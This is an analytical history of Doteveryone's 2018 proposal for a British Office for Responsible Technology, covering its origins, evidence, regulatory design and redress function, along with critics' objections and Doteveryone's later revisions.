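# Doteveryone's proposal for an Office for Responsible Technology

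## The call for an internet regulator, 2015 to mid-2018

In October 2018 Doteveryone, a British think tank, proposed a public body called the Office for Responsible Technology, which no government ever set up. *Introducing the Office for Responsible Technology*, the post that launched the idea, listed three jobs for it: to strengthen Britain's existing regulators, to inform the public and policymakers about the harms and benefits of digital technology, and to help people settle grievances against digital services. The proposal grew out of Doteveryone's blunter call in May 2018 for an independent internet regulator, an idea that went back to a lecture three years earlier.

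Martha Lane Fox, co-founder of the travel website Lastminute.com and a crossbench member of the House of Lords, gave the Richard Dimbleby Lecture in March 2015. Lane Fox argued in *Dot Everyone* (2015) that big commercial platforms were shaping much of people's digital lives and that the public side of the internet needed more weight. She asked for a new national institution whose three priorities would be to teach everyone, including legislators, about the internet, to bring more women into the technology sector, and to work through ethical questions, such as whether children need their own online rights. The institution would be independent but have a strong mandate from government and "some hard levers", as The Independent reported in *Free the internet from commercial interests, says Martha Lane Fox* (2015).

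More than 10,000 people signed a petition for the institution. In May 2018 Lane Fox told them, in *3 years on and lots has happened*, that it now existed and was Doteveryone. This was only partly true, because Doteveryone was a registered charity, funded by BT, the software company Sage and others, and had no regulatory powers. It had also taken up a narrower theme, which it called responsible technology. That month its chief executive, Rachel Coldicutt, told the House of Lords Communications Committee's inquiry *The internet* (2018) that the term meant technology that is good for everyone and whose consequences somebody has thought about and tried to mitigate.

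### Who regulated what

A regulator can act only on matters within its legal remit, and no regulator in Britain had a remit for the internet as a whole. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller (2018) mapped the related remits in *Regulating for Responsible Technology*, the green paper (consultation paper) that Doteveryone published on 25 May 2018. The October report has the same main title.

Ofcom regulated communications, but its online mandate was limited and mostly concerned media content. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced data protection law against companies and public bodies, and the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation had just raised the ICO's maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) oversaw competition in many online consumer markets. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) dealt with digital matters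 in finance, such as online fundraising and financial firms' resilience to cyberattack. The Electoral Commission enforced spending rules on political campaigns, including digital ones. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), funded by the advertising industry, applied its standards to online adverts, but without the statutory backing it had in television and radio. If an advertiser refused to remove a misleading claim from a website, the ASA could do little more than name the advertiser on its own site.

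The law already applied to the internet. In *Regulating in a digital world* (March 2019), a House of Lords committee pointed out that a threatening message is an offence under the Malicious Communications Act 1988 whether it comes by post or by phone. But the committee also confirmed that no regulator was responsible for the internet in general, and that none had specific responsibility for what users post.

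Responsibility for complaints was also divided among several bodies. Redress means putting things right for a person who has come to harm, through a correction, an apology, compensation or a change of practice. In many industries it is provided by an ombudsman, an independent body that settles complaints against organisations without a court case. The internet had no ombudsman, so people had to work out where to complain. *Better Redress for the Digital Age* (Massey, Pope and colleagues, 2020) listed some of the options: the ICO for misuse of data, Action Fraud or Citizens Advice for scams, the ASA for adverts, and one of two press bodies for online news, if the publisher had signed up. A member of one of Doteveryone's focus groups wondered whether the internet had an ombudsman and, if so, who it was.

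### The survey and its limits

That remark comes from the research on which Doteveryone built its case. *People, Power and Technology* (Doteveryone, 2018) reports that the polling company BritainThinks surveyed 2,538 people in December 2017, 2,038 of them online and 500 by telephone. BritainThinks chose the telephone group from people who used the internet at most once a week, if at all, because an online poll would have missed them. It weighted the answers by age, gender and region to match the British adult population. Only the online group got the detailed questions. Focus groups with 32 people from Watford and Leeds had met in July 2017.

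Half the respondents said the internet had made life a lot better for people like themselves, but only 12% saw a very positive effect on society, and another 44% a fairly positive one. Asked who should enforce rules that make digital companies treat customers, staff and society fairly, 66% named government, 61% the companies themselves and 60% an independent body; people could evidently choose more than one. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller cited the same survey's finding that only 36% thought government was currently able to deal with the problems they had with the internet. In October 2018 Doteveryone also reported from this research that 92% wanted a single place to find out their rights online and 28% felt they knew where to go for help.

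The timing of the research strengthens Doteveryone's case. BritainThinks finished its fieldwork before the news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited Facebook users' data, so the unease was not a reaction to that scandal. The gap between 92% and 28% is also good evidence that people were confused.

The survey is much weaker evidence for a new regulator, since a well-run website could tell people their rights. The 60% who favoured an independent body were answering a question that mentioned neither its cost nor its powers, and slightly more respondents favoured leaving the job at least partly to the companies. Coldicutt told the peers that there was a "clear appetite" for additional regulation. Ofcom's *Internet users' experience of harm online* (2018), a survey of 1,686 internet users that summer, found more mixed views. Opinion was split on whether existing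 rules were enough, though few people wanted less regulation, and a significant share did not understand the rules. In the same survey, 59% of users raised a concern about the internet unprompted and 79% did once the interviewer had read out a list, which shows how much the answers depended on the way the question was asked.

Opinion data can also understate a problem, because people do not complain about what they cannot see. A second report on the BritainThinks survey, also titled *People, Power and Technology* (Miller, Coldicutt and Kitcher, 2018), found that 83% of respondents did not know that companies can collect information about them from what other people share. Almost half had never noticed online prices changing as they searched. Polling customers is therefore a poor way to find out whether a retailer quietly charges some of them more than others. That requires examining how companies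 and their regulators work, which was the task of the green paper.

### The diagnosis

Doteveryone had outlined its answer in April 2018. Its *Accountability in the digital age* argued that digital companies cut across so many industries that no sectoral regulator (a body that oversees one industry or subject) could cover everything they did, and that new laws took too long to pass. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller worked out the details after a month of conversations with regulators, lawyers, academics and technologists.

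Some practices fell between regulators' remits. Advertising that uses personal information concerns both the ASA, which regulates advertising, and the ICO, which regulates the use of personal data, yet neither body, they wrote, was looking at it directly. Regulators also lacked technical staff. Christopher Wylie, the Cambridge Analytica whistleblower, had told MPs that the ICO kept asking him questions a database engineer would not need to ask. The Information Commissioner said she needed many more people, on salaries that matched their expertise. Cars and household goods were also being connected to the internet, which created security and data problems for regulators that had no experience of either.

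Ohrvik-Stott and Miller also argued that regulators acted too late. Their example was the Electoral Commission, whose reports on campaign finance appeared weeks after the vote, when they could no longer change the result. The example may show less than they wanted, because after the 2017 election the Commission had itself asked for clearer reporting of online spending and for labels on digital adverts showing who had paid for them. It seems to have known what was missing, but it needed a change in the rules.

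Their complaint about social harm is harder to pin down, and perhaps more important. Regulators mostly protect individual people's data, safety and money. Biased algorithms, compulsive use of devices and growing inequality show up only across large groups of people, and got less attention. The green paper contains little evidence of how large these harms were, and its authors knew this. They suggested, among other things, an index to compare the severity of online harms, modelled on existing indices for crime and drugs.

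They found few routes to redress outside the courts. The ICO handled data rights, while Ofcom and Ombudsman Services, a private complaints body, could help only with internet providers. People also could not easily act together. When Thames Water misreported its sewer flooding, the water regulator Ofwat got £7 million returned to customers. Parliament had just declined to add a comparable route for groups of people to the Data Protection Bill, although the ICO supported one.

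The most developed part of the argument concerns competition. Competition regulators have traditionally judged mergers by their effect on prices. If two free messaging services merge, the price stays at zero whatever the new owner does with users' data, so a regulator that looks only at prices sees no harm. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller suggested that American regulators might have blocked Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp if they had counted lost privacy as a harm to consumers.

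Profits can also mislead. Many platforms lose money until they have enough users. After that, each new user makes the service more valuable to the others, and it can quickly dominate its market. A regulator that waits for high profits therefore acts when that dominance is already hard to undo. Platforms make the problem worse when they buy small rivals early, because nobody can be sure which start-ups would have become competitors. It is also difficult to show that companies knowingly colluded when software sets their prices.

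These arguments are persuasive about the test but less so about the need for another institution, since Parliament could have told the CMA to weigh privacy and future competition alongside price. The CMA was already planning a data unit and consulting on modern consumer markets, though Ohrvik-Stott and Miller took this as a sign of how slowly regulators moved.

### Four ideas for regulating

Much of the debate in 2018 was about whether social media companies were publishers, and so liable for everything their users posted. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller thought this was a distraction. Natasha Tusikov of York University told them that companies are often bad at telling legal material from illegal, so when they fear liability they block legitimate material too, which harms free expression.

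William Perrin, a former civil servant who had helped to set up regulators, proposed a different starting point, a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The law already places one on people who control buildings. *Notes on the public debate about digital responsibility* (Shipp, 2018) cites the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, which requires that visitors be reasonably safe. Under such a duty, a platform company would have to identify the harms arising from its service, act on them and show a regulator what it had done. The regulator would judge the company's system rather than individual posts. The difficulty is deciding which harms count, and the green paper proposes only that a regulator work out a definition of "online health and safety" with academics and civil society. The government later adopted the duty of care for its own plans.

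The precautionary principle is stricter. Where there are reasonable grounds to think that an activity does harm, but no proof yet, the organisation behind it must show that it is reasonably safe. In environmental law, the Environment Agency can issue a "stop notice" that halts an activity until the organisation has done so. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller imagined the same for technology, so that a company might have to switch off an algorithm until an independent auditor had tested it for discrimination. They did not say how much preliminary evidence would justify a stop. A low standard would let a regulator halt useful products on a suspicion, but a high one would mean the notice came as late as any other remedy. They also worried that heavy duties could ruin small companies and so help the established giants, and suggested lighter rules for companies below some threshold of users, market value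 or social impact.

Scrutiny of design would begin before a product reaches the public. Developers would assess its likely effects on society, and a regulator could audit their process and step in where a design fell short. The ICO's "privacy by design" guidance already took this approach to personal data. Coldicutt gave the peers the example of "dark patterns", screens that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as agreeing to share a contact list. She thought standards against them would be fairly easy to write.

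Harry Armstrong of the innovation foundation Nesta contributed the idea of anticipatory regulation, in which rules develop step by step with the technology. The regulator gathers evidence from the start, asks the public what it wants, for example through citizens' juries, and systematically looks for risks and opportunities before they are widespread, a practice called horizon scanning. Britain had working examples. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority reviewed coming clinical developments every year and revised its guidance in response, and the FCA ran "sandboxes" in which firms tested products on real customers under supervision.

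Some of these ideas are in tension. A sandbox allows a product into the market to learn what it does, while a stop notice keeps the product out until its effects are known. A regulator could use both, for different levels of danger, but it would need a rule for choosing between them. The green paper has no such rule and presents the issue as a question for its readers.

### The call and the consultation

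Ohrvik-Stott and Miller decided that Britain needed an independent regulatory body. They thought it had to be independent because government was itself a large user of data and automated decisions and should face the same scrutiny as industry. Another reason, given by Jack Stilgoe of University College London, was that governments seldom think past the next election.

The new body would build up technical expertise, look out for emerging issues, advise the sectoral regulators and co-ordinate them on issues that crossed their boundaries. It would also bring people together around a long-term vision for the internet, educate the public and act as an ombudsman. Although the body had "regulator" in its title, most of this work consisted of helping others to regulate, and the paper said that a single regulator could not achieve accountability alone. The paper listed many tools the body might use,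 from algorithm audits to a panel on digital standards, but left open which of them it should have.

The Corsham Institute, which responded to Doteveryone's inquiries, had already warned that several bodies were working in this area, or soon would be, and that a new regulator with a broad remit would take a long time to establish. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Internet Society, who gave evidence alongside Coldicutt, objected to the phrase "internet regulation". He told the peers that the cables and protocols that carry data should stay open, and that the behaviour that worried people took place in the services built on top of them. Doteveryone's plan targeted those services, so "internet regulator" was an unhelpful name for it.

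The green paper closed with eleven questions, including which harms needed stronger regulation, how to exempt small firms and how to work with other countries after Brexit. It set a deadline of 22 June 2018 for answers, though Doteveryone's launch post, *Regulating for Responsible Technology*, gave the deadline as 11 July. A white paper with a detailed plan for the regulator was due in July. The plan came out in October, and by then Doteveryone had concluded that a single regulator for the whole internet could not work.

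## The October 2018 design: supporting regulators and gathering evidence

Catherine Miller, Jacob Ohrvik-Stott and Rachel Coldicutt set out the new plan in the report Doteveryone published on 10 October 2018. Ohrvik-Stott explained it in a launch post that day and then in longer posts on each function. *The Office for Responsible Technology*, posted on 18 October, covers the Office's work with regulators, and a second post with the same title, from 26 October, covers research and public information.

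### Giving up the single regulator

Ohrvik-Stott explained in the launch post why Doteveryone had given up the idea of a single "command-and-control" regulator. Digital technology had spread into every sector, so every regulator now had to deal with it. A body in charge of all things digital would have to know about cars, mortgages and hospitals as well as social media. It would end up as "the regulator of everything", as Richard Pope put it in a tweet that Doteveryone quoted.

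Ohrvik-Stott credited this change of mind to the consultation and to 48 interviews, averaging 45 minutes each, with regulators, lawyers, consumer advocates, human rights groups, technologists and others. Such interviews are good evidence of what people in the field are struggling with. They are weaker evidence on what kind of body to set up, because existing regulators would lose influence to a single internet regulator and gain from an Office that trained and advised them. Doteveryone's launch post does not show how many of the 48 held each view, but the argument does not depend on those numbers, because it was already obvious that cars and banks had gone digital.

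Ohrvik-Stott exaggerated in calling the October 2018 design a "significant departure" from the original premise. It was closer to a return to Doteveryone's position in 2017. Ohrvik-Stott and Miller had already conceded in the green paper that one regulator would not be enough, and observed that all regulators were now grappling with internet-related issues. Before that, Doteveryone's *How do you solve a problem like technology?* (2017) had rejected a single technology regulator as authoritarian and easy to break, because technologists would simply give their products another form. It preferred a "systems approach", in which modernised regulators, ombudsmen, consumer groups, workers and investors would all hold technology companies to account.

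The green paper's list of possible tools had the new body auditing algorithms and running sandboxes itself. The October design instead gave most of that work to existing regulators, with the Office helping them. It also gave the Office a task that wasn't in the green paper's lists, reviewing other regulators' powers.

### Reviewing remits

In the October report, Miller, Ohrvik-Stott and Coldicutt placed the Office "above existing regulators" but gave it no general power to command them. The Office would examine the regulators' powers, resources, governance and remits, then publish recommendations to Parliament on what to amend or what new bodies to create.

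Doteveryone doubted that regulators could do this for themselves. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, had found that some regulators were freer than others to point out flaws in their own remits, and Doteveryone's interviews suggested that some were nervous about asking for new powers. The government's Better Regulation Executive already looked for outdated rules, but its purpose was to cut costs for business. The Office would use similar tools, such as impact assessments and market studies, to look for harms to society that existing rules did not cover.

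The October report listed online political advertising among the practices that fell between regulators. If a campaign showed different promises to different groups of voters, the Electoral Commission could check its spending and the ICO its use of personal data, but neither was responsible for making sure that voters could see who had paid for an advert. The Office would consult both regulators, the parties and the platforms to establish what was missing. It might then recommend a law requiring every online political advert to name its funder, with the Commission to enforce it. The Commission's powers would not change unless Parliament passed that law.

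In this case the recommendation would hardly have been new, since the Commission had already asked for such labels, and neither body could change the law. An independent review might still have helped, because politicians can easily dismiss a regulator's request for more power as self-interest. But Doteveryone's posts didn't propose requiring ministers to respond to the Office's recommendations, let alone by a deadline, which would have been an easy improvement.

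### A shared pool of expertise

Regulators need to understand a technology to make good use of wider powers over it. Britain had about 90 regulators, and Doteveryone thought it unreasonable to expect each one to compete with technology companies for expert staff. The Office would therefore keep a central hub of specialists in subjects that many regulators needed, such as cyber security and algorithm testing. If the FCA had to examine an automated lending system, for example, the Office could supply the testing method and the FCA could contribute its knowledge of lending. The Office would also bring regulators together on shared problems, as the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury were planning to do with a joint taskforce on cryptocurrencies.

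The ICO's experience was a good argument for the hub. It had recently received extra money and changed how it hired, but Doteveryone said this had taken the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a surge of work from the new data protection law and repeated public pleas from the Information Commissioner. A small regulator without a scandal could expect to wait longer for similar help.

A hub makes better use of existing specialists but does not increase their number. *The Online Harms White Paper* (2019), Doteveryone's response to government plans for a new online regulator, warned that very few people had the right experience and skills, and that a growing number of institutions were competing with industry for them. The Office would have competed for them too. Doteveryone's partial answer was a staff exchange. Technology executives, ethicists, academics and campaigners would spend time working inside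 regulators, and regulators' staff would spend time in the organisations those people came from. An executive seconded from a platform might then help to regulate a former and future employer, and Doteveryone's October posts contain no rules on such conflicts of interest.

### Looking ahead

The Office would also lead horizon scanning for all regulators and help them set up their own foresight teams. Doteveryone's example was the threat that quantum computers might pose to security, which no single sector would have reason to study on behalf of the rest. The green paper had noted that government already had teams doing this kind of work, but that they were small and their subjects too broad for them to cover digital technology thoroughly.

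In *Digital regulation* (2021), Coldicutt and Sally Sfeir-Tait, a lawyer who runs a regulatory technology company, discussed before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee how much anyone can foresee. Sfeir-Tait thought unintended consequences were impossible to predict and preferred small experiments. Coldicutt, who had run an online community of teenage girls in the late 1990s, replied that she could have told the peers back then that any new technology would speed up talk of eating disorders and self-harm, though not that QR codes would be everywhere in 2021. They agreed that nobody could scan for everything at once. Their exchange suggests that the foresight teams inside regulators, each watching how people behave in one field, were a better idea than a central team watching every field.

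By July 2019, the central role also seemed to overlap with the work of other bodies. Doteveryone counted several with a duty to anticipate new issues, including the Government Office for Science and a proposed Regulatory Horizons Council. It now wanted the Office to coordinate their work and have the network publish regular bulletins so that companies could prepare. This is a smaller job than leading the scanning, and probably more useful.

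### Values and evidence

The Office's second function was to inform the public and policymakers. Ohrvik-Stott argued that technology is not neutral, because investors and designers build their own values into it. The Office would therefore start by consulting the public, industry and academics at length about what they wanted from technology. It would ask, for example, how much free speech people would give up for freedom from abuse, and whether they wanted machines to take over care work. In the green paper, Ohrvik-Stott and Miller had cited genetically modified crops as a warning. Some of their contributors partly blamed the British backlash against the crops on the failure to consult people early.

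The Office would turn the answers into principles, which could guide developers and public funding. Doteveryone also hoped the principles would give regulators more licence to act on harms outside a narrow definition of consumer welfare. This is doubtful, because a principle produced by a consultation cannot extend a regulator's statutory powers. It might affect how the regulator uses its discretion, but anything more would have to go through a remit review and then Parliament.

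The Office would also gather evidence. It would first collect existing research from universities, charities and networks and use it to find the gaps. It would do new research only after that, using its own staff or paying others, for example where a study involved vulnerable people and needed special skills. It would test remedies too, such as attempts to "inoculate" people against misinformation by preparing them for it.

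The companies held much of the missing evidence. Julian Coles, a media policy consultant, appeared with Coldicutt before the House of Lords Communications Committee in May 2018 and cited YouTube's report that software had spotted 98% of the violent extremist content in question. Coles wanted to know when a person checked the software's decisions, which the figure did not show. Academics who studied cyberbullying had told him that they struggled to learn even the basic principles behind the platforms' algorithms.

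Doteveryone therefore wanted the Office to have statutory power to compel the owners of digital technology to hand over the information it needed for research. The Office would keep that information confidential where necessary, to protect intellectual property and encourage companies to co-operate. With this power, it could have required YouTube to provide its records of human checks.

Ohrvik-Stott described this power, the strongest in the first two functions, in two sentences, without explaining what would happen to a company that refused or who would decide what was confidential. If companies could mark most of their data as confidential, the Office would publish findings that no outsider could check. The data would also often be about users, whose privacy is a separate matter from a company's intellectual property. Doteveryone addressed some of these problems in July 2019 by proposing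 that the new online harms regulator give approved researchers access to companies' information, with privacy safeguards.

Google's Claire Lilley told MPs in October 2018 that the evidence "just isn't there at the moment" and that laws made without it could have unintended consequences. Doteveryone quoted the remark as an argument for the Office, but a company can also use it to put off regulation for years. Doteveryone had become more careful by July 2019, when its response on online harms accepted that definitive evidence would always be hard to get while technology moved so fast, and urged the regulator to concentrate on responsible design in the meantime.

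### Public guidance

The Office would share what it learned with the public. It would work with the ICO and the National Cyber Security Centre to warn people about large data breaches and outbreaks of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Longer campaigns would explain how online services make money and personalise what each user sees. Parents could turn to the Office when headlines about screen time conflicted, such as when one likened it to cocaine and another called it good for children.

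Coldicutt herself had given the peers a reason to doubt how much guidance can do. When Coles suggested that companies explain their algorithms at the click of a button, Coldicutt answered that hardly anybody would look, because people were busy and most had no wish to learn more. She preferred the model of Public Health England, the government agency that then worked to improve the nation's health, because it looked after people without requiring them to become experts. Ohrvik-Stott similarly argued that it was unfair to leave people to protect themselves, since the average person would need 250 hours a year to read all the terms and conditions they met online.

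### Can one body do research and promote a vision?

Doteveryone wanted the Office to provide impartial evidence, but also to set out a vision of technology that served society's interests and to help Britain set a "gold standard" for it. These aims can conflict. Suppose the Office had campaigned for years for a limit on how apps hold people's attention. If its own researchers then found that the limit made no difference, they would be under pressure to re-examine the result. If they found that it worked, companies could use the campaign as an excuse to dismiss the finding.

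Public health bodies also have this problem, since they both study smoking and campaign against it. But almost everyone agrees that less disease is better, and doctors can measure disease. People disagree about how to weigh free speech against protection from abuse, and no study can settle that disagreement. A consultation would show what people think, but somebody would still have to choose the questions and decide what to do if the answers were divided, which in a democracy is mostly Parliament's job.

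So one body could do both jobs only if it kept them somewhat separate. The Office could, for example, have published its research plans in advance and left outsiders to evaluate its campaigns. In July 2019 Doteveryone proposed that the online harms regulator take its objectives from the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights. This would also reduce the difficulty, because a regulator that applies an accepted standard has less need to promote its own vision.

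### The cost

Ohrvik-Stott estimated the running cost at about £37 million a year, based on "existing analogous bodies". The launch post neither names those bodies nor divides the sum among the Office's functions, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. It is also unclear whether the figure includes mediation, which the October report proposed that industry should fund.

In the same post, Doteveryone claimed that the value of public trust and responsible innovation would repay the money a hundred times over. That would be £3.7 billion for each year's spending, but the post contains no calculation to support it. Even if Doteveryone had put a monetary value on trust, it would still have had to show how much of the gain was due to the Office and how much to the regulators it advised. The claim was also unnecessary, because an Office that did £38 million worth of good in a year would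 already have been worth having.

### Building on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Doteveryone wanted the government to build on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which the Chancellor had announced in the autumn 2017 budget. Ohrvik-Stott urged ministers to "radically rethink and expand" it until it could take on the Office's responsibilities. The Centre had political support, and its work already overlapped with the Office's first function. Its tasks included advising on gaps in regulation, according to the law firm Covington in *The UK Government's Response to Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018).

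The Office was still very different from the Centre. In the UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), ministers described the Centre's purpose as supporting ethical and innovative uses of data and AI, whereas the Office would cover all digital technology. In a UK Parliament debate that November, minister Margot James told MPs that the Centre was "not a new regulator". It would spend its first year or so advising the government and leading public debate.

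Doteveryone had insisted since the spring that its proposed body be outside government. Coldicutt had told the peers that the government's views of the internet probably needed regulating too. This raised the question of whether a centre that ministers had set up to advise them could become such a body.

In its June 2018 consultation on the Centre, the UK government promised to give the Centre a basis in statute as soon as possible, and called this critical to its independence and authority. The Academy of Medical Sciences replied that without independence nobody could be sure that the Centre's advice was reliable. James repeated the promise in November but said the legislation would come when parliamentary time was available. Until then, the Centre would depend on the ministers whose use of data it might need to criticise.

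The Office needed an Act of Parliament whether it was a new body or an expanded CDEI, because only Parliament could give it the power to compel information from companies. Expanding the CDEI would therefore have saved some time in hiring staff and finding offices, but none in legislating. The same Act could have protected the Office's budget and appointments from ministers, so an expanded CDEI could have been as independent as a new body, at least in law.

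Its habits might have been harder to change. Doteveryone raised this problem in 2019 about Ofcom, which it feared would struggle to develop the culture and technical skills needed to regulate online harms. It suggested a "garage" model, in which a new body would use Ofcom's infrastructure to get started but run itself as an independent satellite. It also wanted a citizens' council to oversee that body's work. Both ideas would have suited an Office that started inside the CDEI, but the October posts contain nothing like either.

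## Complaints and redress: the design, the objections and later work

The Office's third function was to help people get redress when technology harmed them. Members of the public would have dealt directly with this part of the Office, the one Doteveryone later changed its mind about.

### From complaint to backstop

Complaints would go first to the company concerned, because no public body could have handled them all. In its post of 2 November 2018, Doteveryone cited research by Ofcom and the ICO in which 45% of British adults, more than 20 million people, had directly experienced some form of online harm. If one in a hundred of them had complained to the Office, it would have received over 200,000 cases.

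The Office would therefore mostly check how companies handled complaints. In the October report, Miller, Ohrvik-Stott and Coldicutt proposed that it set best-practice standards and audit companies through twice-yearly reports and spot checks on individual cases. Companies would have to display the Office's rating of their complaints process prominently, as restaurants in Wales must display their hygiene scores. If a company consistently and seriously failed to put things right, the Office could impose sanctions, which the November post described as warning notices and fines.

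A rating helps only people who can act on it. A diner who sees a poor hygiene score can eat elsewhere, but someone whose friends all use one social network cannot easily leave it. The sanctions would therefore have mattered much more than the ratings for the dominant platforms.

Some complaints would still end in deadlock or in a bad decision. Ohrvik-Stott gave the example of Twitter, which had to apologise for ruling that a threatening tweet by Cesar Sayoc did not break its rules. American prosecutors later charged Sayoc over explosive devices mailed to prominent politicians. When a company's own process failed, the user could turn to backstop mediation, in which the Office would investigate and settle the dispute. Industry would pay for the mediation, and Miller, Ohrvik-Stott and Coldicutt expected this to give companies a reason to resolve complaints earlier. A charge for each case would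 have this effect, but a flat levy would not, because a company would pay the same however many complaints it ignored.

Companies would have to take part because, according to the October report, businesses join only 6% of cases when taking part is voluntary. A company that expects to lose will stay away. The report also called for the Office to have "teeth" so that everyone complied with its decisions. This makes "mediation" a misleading word, because a mediator helps two sides to agree, while a body that makes binding decisions is closer to a court and needs rules of evidence and a route of appeal. Many of the companies were abroad. Ohrvik-Stott suggested that they might have to name a legal representative in Britain, and that an ombudsman could publicly shame those that refused to comply.

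The plan also covered collective redress, a remedy for a whole group of people harmed in the same way. Ohrvik-Stott gave inaccurate facial recognition and job adverts that discriminate against older people as examples. If one person won a remedy, financial or otherwise, it should be open to everyone with the same problem. The Office would also watch for sudden rises in complaints and warn regulators. In the energy industry, the regulator Ofgem, Citizens Advice and Ombudsman Services already had an agreement to work together in this way.

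### A mortgage priced by an algorithm

The October report illustrated the process with a mortgage. A borrower finds that she is paying more interest than her neighbours and suspects that the algorithm behind her offer is racially biased. Her mortgage broker rejects her complaint, so she takes it to the Office. The Office reviews how the broker handled the dispute, then runs an independent audit of the algorithm to see whether her claim is true.

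An auditor might, for example, give the system pairs of applications with the same income, deposit and credit history but different names or postcodes associated with ethnicity. If the rates differed, those details would be affecting the price. The auditor would then have to decide whether the difference was unlawful. British equality law can allow a rule that disadvantages one ethnic group if the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, such as pricing the risk of default. To judge that, the auditor would need to understand lending as well as software.

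If the audit found unlawful bias, the principle in the November post would extend the borrower's remedy to every customer the system had overcharged, including those who had never suspected it. One persistent complainant could win redress for thousands of people, which is the most attractive feature of the scheme.

It was less clear who would decide her case. Three weeks after the October report, Ohrvik-Stott's post proposed giving disputes over discriminatory mortgage algorithms to the existing financial ombudsman, with new powers to handle them. The post does not quite contradict the report, because Miller, Ohrvik-Stott and Coldicutt had allowed for mediation to pass to existing or future ombudsmen, or to stay within the Office, depending on what the Office's review of regulators found. Waiting for that review was reasonable, but it meant that Doteveryone was asking for a complaints body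 without knowing which complaints it would hear.

### The Open Rights Group's objections

The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights in Britain, responded to the proposal on a page of its wiki named after the report, *Regulating for Responsible Technology*. It liked the idea of a body that would co-ordinate regulators and help them understand technology, but nearly all its criticism concerned the complaints function.

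The group first objected to the breadth of the remit, which ran from social media to transport and the effects of technology on employment. It argued that a complaints body works best in a narrow field, because a broad one sacrifices specialist knowledge. In the mortgage case, financial regulation, competition law and data protection law would decide what the broker could do, and it was unclear what a general technology body could add. Giving the case to the financial ombudsman meets this objection well. The ombudsman already knows about lending, and could borrow a specialist from the Office's pool to test the algorithm.

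However, this solution brings back the confusion that Doteveryone wanted to end. With a separate ombudsman for each sector, the borrower has to work out whether her problem concerns finance, data or discrimination before she can complain. The Office could have avoided this by receiving all complaints itself and passing each one to the right ombudsman, but Ohrvik-Stott's post did not propose that.

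The group also doubted that mediation suited social media. The October report had cited Martin Lewis, the founder of the website MoneySavingExpert, who took Facebook to court over fake adverts that used his image. The group pointed out that this case also involved a third party, the advertiser. Platforms often care little whether a particular post stays up, so a process involving only the complainant and the platform can leave out the person with most to lose. This is a serious problem when a restaurant owner wants a customer's bad review taken down, though it hardly matters when the person left out is a swindler.

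The law already encouraged platforms to remove material in such disputes, because a platform could become liable for unlawful material once someone had reported it. Doteveryone's funding plan could have strengthened that incentive. If a platform pays for every complaint it fails to settle, the cheapest response is to delete the post, unless the person who wrote it can bring a case too. A fair scheme would have had to give both users the same rights, but the November post dealt only with disputes between users and companies.

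The group's most serious objection concerned free speech. Platforms' terms forbid many things that the law allows. If the Office ordered a platform to apply its terms properly, a state body would be restricting lawful speech on the basis of a private contract. Governments could then press platforms to tighten their terms and leave the Office to enforce them. The group accepted that Doteveryone did not intend this.

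Courts enforce private contracts without being called censors, but they do not audit the companies that appear before them or publish ratings of them. A platform would have strong reasons to please a body that did both. Referring cases to sector ombudsmen would not solve this problem, because social media had no ombudsman. Ohrvik-Stott wanted Parliament to create one, and gave harmful but legal speech as an example of a gap a new ombudsman could fill.

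In July 2019 Doteveryone recommended the United Nations' human rights principles for the online harms regulator, which answers part of the objection. An ombudsman who applied human rights standards could find a platform's terms too strict, rather than only enforce them. Doteveryone also opposed giving ministers the final say over some of the regulator's codes of practice, and withholding that power would have made political pressure harder to apply. But the principles only require a regulator to balance free expression against freedom from abuse. A public body would still have to decide, case by case, how to strike that balance for speech that Parliament had chosen not to ban.

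The Open Rights Group preferred independent self-regulation by the industry. That would keep the state out of decisions about speech, but it has the same weakness that lay behind the 6% figure. The ASA's trouble with online advertisers had shown this weakness.

The group was right on its last point, that one body did not have to both co-ordinate regulators and handle complaints. Doteveryone wanted the two together partly so that complaints would give early warning of new problems, but separate bodies can share information, as under the energy agreement that Ohrvik-Stott admired. If the Office had kept the mediation work for itself, it would have had to judge its own performance, which separation would also have avoided.

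### Second thoughts, 2019 and 2020

By July 2019 Doteveryone no longer wanted to copy the ombudsman model. It argued that ombudsmen mostly served people with money, time and connections, that satisfaction with them was low, and that their procedures were too cumbersome for the speed and volume of online complaints. Eight months earlier, Ohrvik-Stott had thought ombudsmen's tools could easily be adapted to digital disputes. Doteveryone still insisted that people needed somewhere to turn when a company's answer did not satisfy them, and it asked the government to consult further on what that should be.

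The government had asked whether designated bodies should be able to bring super-complaints, in which an organisation reports a systemic problem to a regulator, which must respond. Consumer groups could already do this in some industries. *Better Redress for the Digital Age* cites a complaint by the consumer group Which? to the rail regulator that most passengers did not know about or claim the compensation due to them for delays. Doteveryone supported super-complaints but warned that no organisation had the capacity to bring them for online harms that cost people no money. Until one did, Doteveryone wanted the regulator to impose heavier penalties when a harm affected a large group, and to make the company warn all its users.

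Doteveryone also wanted the regulator to have a "societal harms unit", whose social scientists, software engineers and data scientists would open their own investigations where they suspected such harms. The regulator could then order a company to change its design, for instance where a recommendation system promoted harmful material disproportionately to certain groups. For hidden discrimination this is better than any complaints process, because no victim has to notice it first. The borrower in the mortgage example could complain only because she knew what her neighbours paid, but someone whom an algorithm excludes from a service because of what it infers about her age or background may never find out. The unit's weakness is that somebody must decide what counts as harm to society, which Doteveryone had found difficult since the green paper.

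For the 2020 edition of *People, Power and Technology*, Miller and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people online between 25 February and 1 March 2020, and held video focus groups with 30 people in the first days of the coronavirus lockdown. In the survey, 26% said they had reported a problem online and nothing had happened as a result, and 55% wanted more places to seek help. According to Doteveryone's *Executive Summary*, only 34% knew where to go when something went wrong, and only half of those who had reported something to a website or app thought doing so had been effective.

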